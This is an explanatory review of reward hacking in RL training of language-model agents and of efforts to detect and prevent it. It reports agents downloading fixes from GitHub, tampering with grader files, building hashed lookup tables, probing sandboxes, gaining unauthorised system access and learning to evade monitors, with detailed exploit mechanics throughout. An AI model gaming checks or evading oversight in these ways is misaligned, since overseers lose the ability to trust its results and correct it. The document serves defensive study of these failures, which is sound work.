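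The policy then found the solutions elsewhere. In one audit after the rebuild, 24 of 66 OpenSWE sessions downloaded the project or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest, and received about 87% of all the reward in that sample. In SWE-rebench V2, downloads accounted for 11 of the 19 full rewards.

To stop this, the team put a proxy outside the sandbox that allows or refuses each request by its host, path and method. Switching off the network would have stopped it, but many environments need the network to install software. An environment can use loose rules during setup and tighten them before the agent's first command.

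Even sites that an agent legitimately needs can hold the answer. For example, the public service for downloading packages in the Go programming language will supply any later version of the project that the agent is meant to repair. The rules therefore have to block that project and its copies before they allow other Go packages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a stricter policy of training its frontier models without any live internet access, mainly to contain them.

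Network rules cannot remove what a model remembers from pretraining. In a cricket-betting environment, the policy won 61.8% of its bets, compared with the 57.5% expected if the market was well calibrated. The model may have remembered some of the results, although the figures alone do not prove it. In a catastrophe-insurance environment, the team altered the historical storms so that the policy could not recognise the season.

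Other graders relied on files that the agent could change. One proof checker compared only the types of definitions, so the agent could rewrite their contents. A test runner read the reward from a file that the agent could create. The agents had administrator rights inside the sandbox, so they could replace almost any file, including the tools that a grader might use to detect tampering.

Zarov and colleagues responded by treating everything inside the sandbox as untrusted. Reference answers stay on a separate server, and hidden tests enter the sandbox only when grading starts. The server also lists the compiler files and graded inputs at the start and compares that list with a later one. An agent can reset a file's modification time, but not its change time, which the operating system records separately. Tools inside the sandbox still produce the lists, so an agent that replaced several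 of these tools in a coordinated way could hide its changes. The team never saw this happen, and it logs every tool call outside the sandbox.

### Programs that borrow someone else's work

In several environments, the agents have to build a large program, such as a database server, compiler or emulator, from scratch in a given language. Hidden test cases check the program's output. In the first delegation hack the auditors found, a "Rust" version of the Redis database simply started a server written in Python.

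The environment was supposed to run each submission in a restricted sandbox, which would have blocked this. But the sandboxing tool failed when run with administrator rights, and the grader silently ran the submission without the sandbox. In other sessions, a Markdown parser contained a copy of an existing library under a new name, and a C compiler produced programs that called gcc, the standard C compiler.

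Even a working sandbox would have limited only what a program can do while running. An agent could still compile an interpreter or a table of answers into the program itself, so the team added checks on the source and the build. For Rust, the build now forbids unsafe code, which could otherwise start other programs undetected. It also rejects any program that imports functions for starting another process, allows only approved dependencies, and runs on a machine image without Python. Each language needs its own version of these checks. For example, OCaml has no setting that bans unsafe code, so the team searches the source for the modules that permit it.

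The clearest example of a lookup table also came from the C-compiler task. The agents could see the test programs and had gcc, which the task used to assemble and link their output, so they could get the correct output for every visible test without writing a compiler. The environment's designers had expected an agent to store the answers, so they graded submissions on copies of the test programs with different variable names and spacing.

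One agent wrote a lookup table that worked despite those alterations. Its code replaced every name in a program with the same placeholder, removed comments and the original spacing, and computed a hash (a short fingerprint) of what remained. For example, `int total = 5;` and `int x7=5;` both become `int NAME = 5 ;`, so they have the same hash and lead to the same stored answer. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best genuine compiler.

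Zarov and colleagues then changed the test programs in ways that this treatment does not undo, such as writing constants differently and adding redundant parentheses. The table then failed to match 98.6% of the programs. But an agent could write a normaliser that undoes those changes too, so the complete fix is to generate new programs for each build. Auditors should also look at the best sessions, because any rule that selects rollouts by high score would pick the one with the 1,247 first. They cannot tell from the score alone whether it came from a hack or a breakthrough.

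### Scoring an answer that never changes

In one graphics task, the agents write a driver for OpenGL ES 2, a standard for drawing images. The driver must compile shaders, small programs that tell a graphics chip how to draw. In 93% of the visible compilation cases, the correct result is an error, so a driver that rejects every shader gets those cases right without compiling anything.

The policy found a way to score well with a compile function that always fails. The three best submissions scored between 0.71 and 0.76 on the whole task, and about 80% of each score came from that function. The best driver that did not exploit the grader scored 0.37.

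The Youden index, J, can measure a driver's answers as well as a grader's errors:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Here sensitivity is the share of valid shaders that the driver accepts, and specificity is the share of invalid shaders that it rejects. The last row below shows an invented driver that actually checks the shaders but makes mistakes.

| Driver | Valid shaders accepted | Invalid shaders rejected | Raw accuracy | J |
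|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 0% | 100% | 0.93 | 0 |
| Always succeeds | 100% | 0% | 0.07 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Partly works | 80% | 90% | 0.89 | 0.70 |

If the reward were raw accuracy, training would favour the driver that always fails over the one that partly works. Using J instead gives the constant answers and the coin flip a reward of zero.

A formula that rules out constant answers can still reward guessing. In one environment, the task was to write code that distinguishes valid cryptographic inputs from invalid ones. For each group of inputs, the environment multiplied the success rates on valid and invalid inputs. A constant answer earns 1 × 0 = 0, as intended, but random guessing earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a quarter of the group's credit. Zarov and colleagues simulated such a guesser and found that it would have scored about 12,200, eight times as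 much as a partial reference implementation.

Constant answers can also keep a policy from learning the task. In an environment for building a WebAssembly interpreter, a program that printed "error" for every input scored 28.74, 75% of the best score from a genuine attempt. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended at exactly that score. If most attempts in a group printed "error", an early but genuine interpreter that scored 15 would get a negative advantage, so training would steer the policy away from writing interpreters before they became good enough to outscore the constant answer.

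The same problem arises when a score measures similarity. In one chemistry task, the policy had to name ingredients that could make a given molecule. The grader compared the chemical fingerprints of the proposed and true ingredients. A molecule shares much of its fingerprint with its ingredients, so submitting the molecule itself scored 0.67, while wrong answers from genuine attempts averaged between 0.37 and 0.59.

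Most of the repairs subtract the score a trivial answer would earn. The team also added permanent tests that submit trivial answers to the grader: an empty output, a constant answer, "always pass" and "always fail". Each must score about zero. Developers can run such tests before training because they need no rollouts or attacker.

### Wrong zeros and wrong blocks

Much of the audit concerned sessions that failed for reasons unrelated to the agents' work. If a crash produces an error, the training software can drop or retry the session, but if the environment returns a reward of zero instead, the policy trains on it as though its work had been wrong.

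Suppose two of eight attempts at a bug are correct, but one of them takes so long to test that the grader times out and returns 0. The one attempt with a reward of 1 gets an advantage of +2.65, while the other correct attempt gets −0.38, the same as the six failures. If slow programs often time out, the policy learns to avoid slow programs, even correct ones. Checking only for undeserved high scores would miss this systematic error.

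Repairs can create the same problem. In 23 environments, the team had to fix faults such as checks that blocked honest builds or output limits that hid results from the agents. The team therefore tests new checks on real rollouts, uses checks made while a program runs only to issue warnings, and re-evaluates a block at every call so that one mistake does not end the session.

The team also rejected a rule that grading must stop whenever the sandbox fails, because an agent could have disabled the sandbox to turn a low score into an error and leave the session ungraded. The agents did sometimes attack the platform. The auditors saw probing in 25 environments, including 23 of 146 sessions of a hacking exercise. In some cases an agent tried to kill or trace the program that runs its commands, which only ended its session. The auditors found no case of an agent obtaining credentials.

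### How much the Avalon audit can show

Zarov and colleagues report that rollouts revealed many kinds of flaw before code review did, which is a good reason to keep auditing during a run. But code review might have been able to find those flaws too, and several of them, such as the leftover git history, would be easy to check for in advance. The claim is also hard to quantify because the team does not report how many flaws it had removed before launch.

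The account comes from the team that built and trained the system. The team did no control run with the flawed environments left unfixed, so the account cannot show how much the 305 fixes changed the final model. There is also no independent count of the flaws the audit missed. The evidence for individual hacks is stronger, because the team rebuilt the submissions and read what each one did.

The shift from git to GitHub is similarly well documented, but the policy may have turned to GitHub because the git route was closed, or it may have been learning to use GitHub anyway. Either way, measuring only how often agents use the old exploit would overstate how well the repair worked. An auditor also has to check whether the reward falls in the kinds of sessions where agents used to exploit the flaw, and what agents do in the sessions that still score highly.

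### Reviews and pauses at frontier developers

Frontier developers have published less detail about their environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February, during RL training, Claude Mythos Preview began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It also gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments.

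By spring, Anthropic was adding environments faster than it could review them, because people had to decide each case that automated monitors flagged as suspicious. The company also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the software, and introduced a specification that every reward and environment must meet. It flagged over 10% of the environments for hackable rewards, broken tasks or misconfiguration, and required each of these to pass a new review before returning to training.

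That percentage cannot be compared directly with the 114 repositories that General Reasoning repaired, because the two companies counted different things over different periods. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. A more sensitive monitor would not have helped in those cases, and Anthropic is instead tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

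Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. The pause was mainly about containment. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes. Anthropic also adapted the new monitor so that training would not reward the model for evading it.

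To see how hackable environments affect a model, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that a model had hacked in an earlier run or a reviewer had found hackable. In simulated tests, the trained model tampered with its own reward function and attacked simulated outside systems to succeed at its tasks. Before this training, the model did not behave as badly, which is good evidence that the training caused the change. But every environment in the set was hackable, so the experiment does not show what happens when hackable tasks are a small part of a normal mix.

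When Anthropic later investigated the unauthorised access, it used a simple filter on a much larger scale, searching about 481 million transcripts, including RL rollouts, for signs of internet access such as web addresses. This left 9.2 million, about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. An earlier search by an AI agent had missed some transcripts with internet access, including those containing one of the four incidents. Anthropic also found examples in its RL rollouts of the biased reasoning behind the incidents, but they did not become more common during training, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding that reasoning.

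In late September, OpenAI set out its own plans in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. The long-term aim is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that both agents and people review the training data, and that graders penalise attempts to exploit an environment. They also recommend storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them later, which matters for audits that rely on them.

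The guidelines also say that automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought. Both companies have made this mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's finding that graders had read the chain of thought in some of the RL training for its recent models.

Outside assessors may soon check some of this. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four independent assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have access to relevant training data and checkpoints to assess the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. Apollo plans to publish a report on training incentives. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding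 merely because it is unfavourable.

### Rewarding the policy for reporting a flaw

The policy is often the first to find an exploit, so another approach is to reward it for reporting exploits. In this proposal, which is still untested, the policy has a tool for declaring a task hackable and explaining how. If the report is accepted, the policy's reward is slightly higher than it would be for passing the task, for example 1.1 instead of 1. Developers then repair or remove the environment and check others for the same flaw.

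The reports need checking, or the policy could report every task as hackable. One way to check them is to require two short submissions that differ by only a few lines. Both must obviously fail to do the task, but the one with the exploit must pass and the other must not. The developer can run both, and a judge only has to confirm that neither is a real solution, which is usually much easier than judging a full attempt at the task. This method works better for tests with a clear pass mark than for a judge that gives partial credit.

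The size of the bonus is harder to settle. Suppose an exploit always earns 1, an accepted report earns 1.1 and a rejected one earns nothing. Reporting a real flaw earns more on average than exploiting it only if judges accept more than 91% of true reports, since 1/1.1 is 0.91. On a task with no flaw that the policy solves 5% of the time, honest attempts earn 0.05 on average, so false reports earn more if judges accept more than about 4.5% of them. A larger bonus makes true reports more attractive but also false ones, especially on hard tasks. A penalty for false reports would help, though a policy that is unsure whether it has found a flaw might then not report it.

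The bonus also does not stop training from reinforcing the exploit. If a group of eight rollouts contains three hacks, one accepted report and four failures, GRPO gives the report an advantage of +1.14 and each hack +0.95, so the update still makes hacking more likely. To prevent this, the developer has to use the report to find and regrade the hacks in the same group before the update, and may also have to go back to an earlier checkpoint if older rollouts contain many more hacks.

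Developers could mix in some tasks with known flaws, to see whether the policy reports or exploits them, and some they believe are secure, to catch false reports. But secure tasks are hard to find. When Wang and colleagues patched benchmarks against their attacking tool, it soon found new exploits in most of them. A policy that reported such a flaw in a supposedly secure task would be penalized for a correct report.

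A policy also can't report flaws it doesn't notice. Many of the wrong programs that passed in Zhang's experiment probably contained ordinary bugs, which the policy had no reason to treat as exploits. Rewarding a policy for finding flaws may also make it better at finding them, which would help it exploit environments that lack the reporting tool.

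## How many rollouts to read, and how reliable the detectors are

Once someone has described a hack, an auditor can search the saved rollouts for it. A programmed rule is enough if the hack always leaves the same trace. Otherwise a person or a model has to read rollouts, and the auditor has to decide how many.

### The size of the sample

Suppose a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of rollouts. The chance that n randomly chosen rollouts contain no instance of it is

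(1 − p)^n

If the behaviour occurs in 0.5% of rollouts, a sample of 100 misses it about 61% of the time, and reducing that to 5% takes about 600 rollouts. A training step of 8,000 rollouts contains about 40 instances, and the update can reinforce each of them.

If an auditor reads n rollouts and none shows the behaviour, they can be about 95% confident that its rate is below 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)^n is close to 5%. If 100 rollouts show no instances, the rate could still be almost 3%, or 240 instances per training step. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take three million rollouts, more than half of what DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced in its whole run.

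These figures assume the reader recognises every instance. A reader who spots only half of them would miss the behaviour in 78% of samples of 100 rollouts.

They also depend on the auditor picking each rollout independently, rather than reading whole groups. Suppose the policy hacks half of its attempts at 1% of the tasks and never hacks the others. The overall rate is still 0.5%, and reading one rollout from each of 100 tasks misses the hack 61% of the time. Reading all 16 rollouts from each of six tasks takes about as much work but misses the hack 94% of the time, because the six tasks probably don't include one that the policy hacks.

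### Reading the rollouts that earned the most

Sampling only from passing rollouts is more efficient than sampling from all rollouts, because training reinforces a hack only if it earns reward. Suppose 10% of rollouts pass, including all of the 0.5% that hack. Hacks then make up 5% of passing rollouts, and a random sample of 100 passing rollouts would miss the hack only 0.6% of the time. This advantage shrinks as the policy improves. If 80% of rollouts pass and 0.5% still hack, a sample of the same size would miss the hack 53% of the time.

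A sudden rise in reward narrows the search further. If the pass rate on a task jumps from 5% to 50%, and the old way of passing still accounts for 5 points, then nine in ten passing rollouts use something the policy has just learned. Reading a few of them will usually show whether it is a hack. Reading high-reward rollouts would also have exposed the GitHub downloads that accounted for most of the reward in OpenSWE.

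Selecting rollouts by reward leaves out failed attempts to hack, which could be an early sign that the policy is about to find a working exploit. It also distorts estimates of how common a behaviour is, so an auditor still needs to read some randomly chosen rollouts.

### Why most flags can be wrong

An automated detector can check every rollout, but it also raises false alarms. Suppose 1% of 10,000 rollouts are hacks, and a detector catches 95% of the hacks (its recall) and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 95 of the 100 hacks and 198 of the other 9,900 rollouts, so only 95 of its 293 flags, about one in three, are correct.

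The share of flags that are right is called precision. With recall r, false-alarm rate f and hack rate p,

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

In this example, perfect recall would raise precision only from 32% to 34%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 49%. Precision also depends on how common the hack is. The same detector's flags are correct 5% of the time when 0.1% of rollouts are hacks, and 92% of the time when 20% are. The detector is therefore least precise when a hack has just appeared and is still rare, which is when finding it would help most.

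The number of flags is also a poor measure of how often the policy hacks. If a fraction F of rollouts get flagged, the estimated hack rate is

p = (F − f) / (r − f)

In the example, F is 2.93%, which gives the correct hack rate of 1% if the auditor uses the true false-alarm rate of 2%. If the auditor believes the false-alarm rate is 1.5%, the estimated hack rate is about 1.5%, and if they believe it is 2.5%, the estimate is about 0.5%. For rare hacks, someone therefore has to check a sample of the flags by hand.

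### Language-model judges

LLM judges detect cheating very well when tasks are small and the right answer is clear. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested them on programming-contest problems that an agent can cheat on. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 flagged one honest solution and missed no known hacks. But many judges missed hacks on a problem that had an incorrect test case. *EvilGenie* warns that judging is probably much harder on larger codebases with more complex goals.

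A transcript may not contain the evidence a judge needs. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) collected 456 agent runs that people had checked for hacks. A detector that saw only the transcripts was 36% accurate, although 69% of the runs contained a hack. The paper's own system was 96% accurate. It also uses records from the evaluation software, which can include facts that a transcript omits, such as what the grader received as input and where the reward came from.

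One of their tasks is to group telecom records that refer to the same thing. Some agents wrote a program to match the records, while another downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. The honest and copied submissions earned the same reward, and nothing in the submitted file shows how the agent produced it.

Asking a second judge helps less than it might seem to. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 93.6% of runs. But on 25 cases that people also labelled, each judge matched the human label only 19 times. The two judges agreed on 23 of those cases, and matched the human label in only 18 of the 23. Most of the 25 cases were deliberately difficult, so the judges are probably more accurate on ordinary runs.

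*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that judges made mistakes because they trusted the agent's own account of its work too much and tended to dismiss deliberately degraded solutions as poor engineering. In the sample examined, every judge flagged the same 3.5% of harmless rollouts. A vote among the judges would not remove these false alarms, and if 1% of rollouts were hacks, the false alarms would outnumber the hacks by more than three to one.

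### Probes on the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It needs little extra compute because the policy has already produced the activations while writing its answer.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) built a labelled collection of 173,561 coding attempts by Qwen3-8B and trained probes on part of it. On unseen problems, a detector that combined the probes with simple features of the final files reached an AUC of 0.997, meaning that it scored a hack higher than an honest attempt at the same problem 99.7% of the time. The detector took 8 milliseconds to run.

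How well the detectors worked depended heavily on which attempts were labeled as hacks. Detectors trained only on successful hacks classified failed attempts as harmless, for example when an agent deletes one failing test but still fails another. On tasks with editable tests, their AUC for finding attempted hacks was between 0.133 and 0.650, where 0.5 is chance. Labeling all attempts as hacks, including failed ones, raised the range to 0.962–0.998.

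A high AUC doesn't show that detecting the hacks requires activations. When agents could edit the tests, 98.2% of the hacks in Jiang and colleagues' test data did so. Comparing the test file with the original would also flag nearly all of those hacks, along with any harmless edits.

In one arithmetic task, a probe added almost nothing to checking the output. The grader had a planted bug that made it accept one wrong answer, and the prompt displayed that answer as a hint. Qwen2.5-0.5B learned to copy the hint within about five training steps. The probe reached an AUC of 0.998, but checking whether the answer matched the hint caught every hack. Before the model began writing, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe did little better than chance. The experiment covered only one small model and a blatant hack, and probes may be more useful where no simple check of the output exists.

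### Testing whether a score depends on formatting

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, look for responses that win over an LLM judge through their formatting. They make five versions of a response with the same content in a different format, and five with the same format but paraphrased or condensed content. They then calculate

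G = Δ_fmt / (Δ_fmt + Δ_cnt + ε)

Here Δ_fmt is the average drop in score when the format changes, Δ_cnt is the average drop when the content changes, and ε is a tiny constant. A response counts as gaming the judge if G is above a threshold, which the paper sets at 0.6.

In one example, the score of a clear and concise summary drops by 0.08 when its format changes and by 0.15 when its content changes, so its G is 0.35. The score of a repetitive answer full of bullet points drops by 0.31 when its format changes but rises by 0.12 when its content changes, so its G is 1.63. Akter and colleagues say that G always lies between 0 and 1, but this holds only if neither drop is negative. If changing the content had raised the second response's score by 0.40, G would have been negative and the response would have passed.

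Their full detector also tracks whether the judge's scores are drifting from people's, and checks for faulty reasoning behind correct answers. On 1,200 responses labelled by people, they report precision of 74.2% and recall of 78.6%. These figures match the best of the eight combinations of task and judge, and the averages are about 72% and 76%. In a separate test on 2,156 episodes from games and simulated control tasks, precision was 78.4% and recall 81.7%.

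About 17% of the 1,200 responses gamed the judge. If 1% had, only about 11% of the detector's flags would be correct, given its reported false-alarm rate of 6.2%.

In runs with ten checkpoints, the detector typically raised an alarm three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality. But the formatting test alone caught only 11–18% of confident hallucinations, flattery and invented citations, because those do not depend on format. Tracking the gap between the judge's scores and human scores caught 67–71% of them.

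### Planting hacks to test detectors

Measuring a detector's accuracy requires rollouts whose correct labels are known. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, get these labels by planting hacks in text games such as Wordle and Battleship. They add a simulated file system to each game. In single-player games, it contains a hidden file with the solution, or game code with a bug that the agent can exploit. In two-player games, it contains the opponent's instructions, which the agent can read or add to. Software processes every action and records when the agent uses a planted hack, so no judge is needed. An auditor can then run a detector on the same transcripts and count the recorded hacks it misses.

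Across 12 models, agents used a planted hack in an average of 17.2% of trajectories, each consisting of three games in a row. The rates varied greatly with the type of hack, so how often a model uses one type is a poor guide to how often it will use another. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited the bugs in 28% of trajectories, while GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60%. In a separate experiment, most models hacked more often when the games were harder.

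The labels have limits. The software records that an agent opened a file, but not whether it meant to cheat or was just exploring. An agent may also find a hack that nobody planted, so an apparent false alarm could be a real detection.

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes djinn, a collection of coding problems with 26 types of exploit. To label solutions, djinn pairs a grader vulnerable to each type with a separate secure grader that checks whether the solution works. A solution that passes only the vulnerable grader is probably a hack, but in early versions many of these solutions were honest programs with bugs that the vulnerable grader had missed.

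### Estimating an exploit rate before exploits are common

EleutherAI also used djinn to try to estimate how likely a model is to exploit a grader while exploits are still too rare to count. The method, importance sampling, makes a rare event common and then corrects for having done so. A second model, the donor, writes the opening of the reasoning, and the model under study continues from there. If the result is an exploit, it counts in proportion to

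(probability that the studied model would write this opening) / (probability that the donor would)

Suppose the donor writes a certain opening 10% of the time and the studied model writes it 0.01% of the time, so each exploit that follows counts as 0.001 of an exploit. If 40% of continuations are exploits, the opening adds 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.001, or 0.004%, to the estimate. This is correct because it equals 40% of 0.01%.

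EleutherAI made the donor by finetuning a copy of the same model, GPT-OSS-20b, on exploits with no reasoning attached. The donor's reasoning still resembled the original model's but often led to exploits. The studied model learned to exploit graders through supervised finetuning instead of RL, partly because Qwen models had rarely learned to hack in earlier RL runs unless the prompt asked them to. EleutherAI compared the estimates with rates measured by sampling the model directly:

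| Checkpoint | Measured exploit rate | Estimated rate | Estimate ÷ measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% | 0.00001 |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% | 0.00001 |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% | 0.18 |
| 76 | 35% | 140% | 3.9 |
| 228 | 61% | 110% | 1.7 |

The early estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude, and some of the later ones were above 100%, which is impossible for a rate. Relying on the early estimates could be dangerous because they make exploits look much rarer than they are. For a run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, the first estimate implies almost no chance of even one exploit, while the measured rate implies about 1,500 exploits, even if the rate never rose.

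The method failed at early checkpoints because the donor reasoned about exploits from the start, while the studied model usually did not. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the studied model's exploits followed reasoning without words such as "cheat" or "bypass", and this share fell to 16.7% by checkpoint 44. The early exploits looked accidental, and the donor's openings rarely led the model to exploit in the way it normally would.

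The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. EleutherAI used the trend to predict which types of exploit would exceed a rate of 10% later in training. The predictions had an AUC of 0.90 from the first two checkpoints and 1.00 from the first three. But there were only 16 cases, and most of the negative ones came from models that had not trained on exploits. Predicting whether one RL run will start to hack would be much harder.

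### Acting on detections during training

During training, a developer can use a detector to lower the reward of flagged rollouts or leave them out of the update. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares these approaches on Qwen3-4B. In its main environment, the model solves programming problems but can also replace the function that runs the tests. Each experiment had ten runs, each with 400 steps of 256 rollouts.

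In an earlier version of this environment, the untrained model tried the hack in only 0.09% of responses, so a random sample of 100 would have missed it 91% of the time. Without a detector, every run on Wong and colleagues' standard problems ended up hacking. Most runs still hacked when the researchers simply penalised rollouts flagged by a probe or an LLM judge.

These detectors were compared with simulated ones, which used the true labels but flipped some at random to lower accuracy to 90%, 70% or 50%. The simulated detectors with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real ones that were equally or more accurate before training. Random mistakes have no pattern for the policy to learn, whereas training against a real detector can teach a model to evade it.

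A detector with 90% accuracy can be enough to make honest attempts earn more than hacks. A passing solution earns 3.5, including 0.5 for compiling, and a flag subtracts 3, so a hack earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. If the policy solves 35% of problems honestly and the detector wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 on average. With these rewards, honest attempts earn more whenever the policy's honest success rate is more than twice the detector's error rate.

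Easier problems reduced hacking even without a detector. On the standard set, which the untrained model solved 20% of the time, all unmonitored runs ended up hacking. On an easier set, which it solved 49% of the time, 60% did, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. This may be because a policy that starts with more honest solutions has more of them to reinforce, as in Moya and colleagues' toy example.

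Small penalties did not stop the hacking. Doubling the penalty and making it proportional to the detector's score suppressed hacking better, but 40% of those runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.

Screening is milder than a penalty because the policy learns nothing from a flagged rollout, whereas a penalty can push it away from the hack. But screening can give the missed hacks more influence on the update. If a step contains 100 hacks and 10 correct solutions, and the detector removes 90 of the hacks, the update still reinforces as many hacks as correct solutions. Wong and colleagues recommend screening when the detector is a probe, although the policy still hacked in some of those runs. They found no benefit from screening with judges.

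A judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work. Four judges scored similarly on a test set, but the policy solved 19.4% of problems honestly after training against GLM 5.1 and 12.7% after training against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before its verdict improved Qwen's accuracy at the end of training but reduced GLM's.

The main probe was trained on other datasets. A probe trained on rollouts from three of the unmonitored runs worked much better, suppressing hacking in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones. This may also explain why Jiang and colleagues had more success with a penalty. They trained their probes on the same kind of coding environment, and strong penalties cut the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%. Training such a probe requires examples of the hack, so it works best for hacks that have already been found.

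Wong and colleagues then tested their recommendations in two other environments. In one, the model answers medical questions and earns partial reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. With more sensitive detectors, easier questions, and either a better judge or a screening probe, the hacking rate fell by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the other, the model writes biographies and can raise its score by inventing details. A better judge reduced hacking by 86 points, but the probe reduced it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during RL.

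An earlier version of the study, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, reported that the best methods prevented a significant increase in hacking while matching the performance of a model trained without the loophole. The later version concludes that no method fully stopped hacking without some loss of performance. It also recommends setting detectors to catch more hacks even if they raise more false alarms. That may suit a detector used to apply a penalty, but a person who has to check every flag would have many more hack-free rollouts to read.

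## Discovering behaviours in rollouts that nobody was looking for

Rules, judges and probes find behaviour that someone has already described or collected examples of. When nobody has named the behaviour, an investigator has to ask more openly what the policy does late in the run that it did not do early on. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried two ways of answering this question for a model that was learning a board game.

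### A model learns to play Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and compete for territories called supply centres. They negotiate before they move, and they can break their promises. Yan and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-235B to play as France and write messages to the other powers. They did two training runs with GRPO, each with 25 steps of 8 groups of 16 games. The model improved in one run but not in the other. Together the runs produced 6,400 rollouts of about 50,000 tokens each, or about 320 million tokens in total.

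The policy earned 1 for each supply centre it gained and lost 1 for each it lost, with a bonus of 0.2 for each centre above its starting number. A malformed tool call reduced the reward by 0.1. To encourage negotiation, the policy also earned 0.02 for every message it sent during a movement phase, so it could earn as much from 50 messages as from the basic reward for capturing a centre. It could also keep a diary, but earned nothing for writing in it.

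### Labelling the text with another model's features

The first method uses a separate model to read the rollouts. Yan and colleagues ran the text through Gemma 3 27B, which took no part in the games, and used a ready-made SAE with 262,000 features to record which features fired on each token. These features serve as labels for the text, whoever wrote it. For example, a feature that fires on references to Napoleon will mark them in any rollout. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* (2025) had already used SAEs this way to compare datasets and find correlations in them.

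Du and colleagues applied an SAE to the policy's activations at the last token of the prompt, so their method can detect internal changes that never appear in the text. Yan and colleagues' method misses these changes because it uses only what the policy writes, but it doesn't need access to the policy's weights.

They applied it to 900 rollouts from the successful run, 36 from each step:

1. Split each rollout into overlapping windows of 1,024 tokens and record up to 100 of the strongest features on each token.
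2. Keep only the features that fire on the policy's own output, so that changes in the other players' messages do not count.
3. Reduce each feature to one number per rollout: whether it fired at all, or its maximum, mean or sum.
4. Correlate that number with the training step.

About 60% of the features correlated positively with the training step. Part of this may reflect length, because longer output raises the sum for almost any feature, and this policy earned reward for writing messages. Yan and colleagues therefore also counted keywords related to the features they examined most closely, and adjusted the counts for length. The adjusted counts rose along with the features.

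The correlation also misses behaviours that become more common and then less common. If a behaviour appears in 10%, 20%, 30%, 20% and 10% of rollouts at five successive checkpoints, its correlation with the training step is zero. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3 on 76 tasks designed to elicit behaviour that would serve almost any goal, such as acquiring resources. The behaviour became more common early in RL, then fell to 22% of tasks at step 800 and 12% in the final model, below its level before RL. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would show only the decline.

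A single feature often means little, even when a language model has described it correctly. Yan and colleagues had a model rate how much each feature revealed about the agent's behaviour, dropped the low-rated ones, and had a model group the rest by theme and direction. One group combined four features for Napoleon, empire and royal titles. The policy, playing France, increasingly wrote as an emperor, and two of the features rose sharply at step 13. Other groups covered switching into foreign languages, issuing ultimatums, and correcting itself mid-thought.

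### Summarising the summaries

The second method uses language models throughout. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each rollout, reducing it from about 50,000 tokens to about 10,000, then condensed the 36 summaries from each step into one of about 10,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 read the resulting 50 summaries, which covered both runs, and proposed hypotheses about how behaviour had changed.

This method adapts one that Anthropic developed to flag harmful use of its models. According to *Reward Hacking*, a secondary guide to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic has also used recursive-summarisation tools to review several hundred thousand transcripts from RL training.

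In the Diplomacy study, the summariser found patterns that only show over a whole game, such as growing hostility to Germany, or offering a pact to a power while planning to attack it. It mostly missed the imperial persona and other habits of wording. This is unsurprising because each step's summary is about 0.6% as long as the rollouts it covers, and the summariser was instructed to look for strategy, diplomatic exchanges and anomalies.

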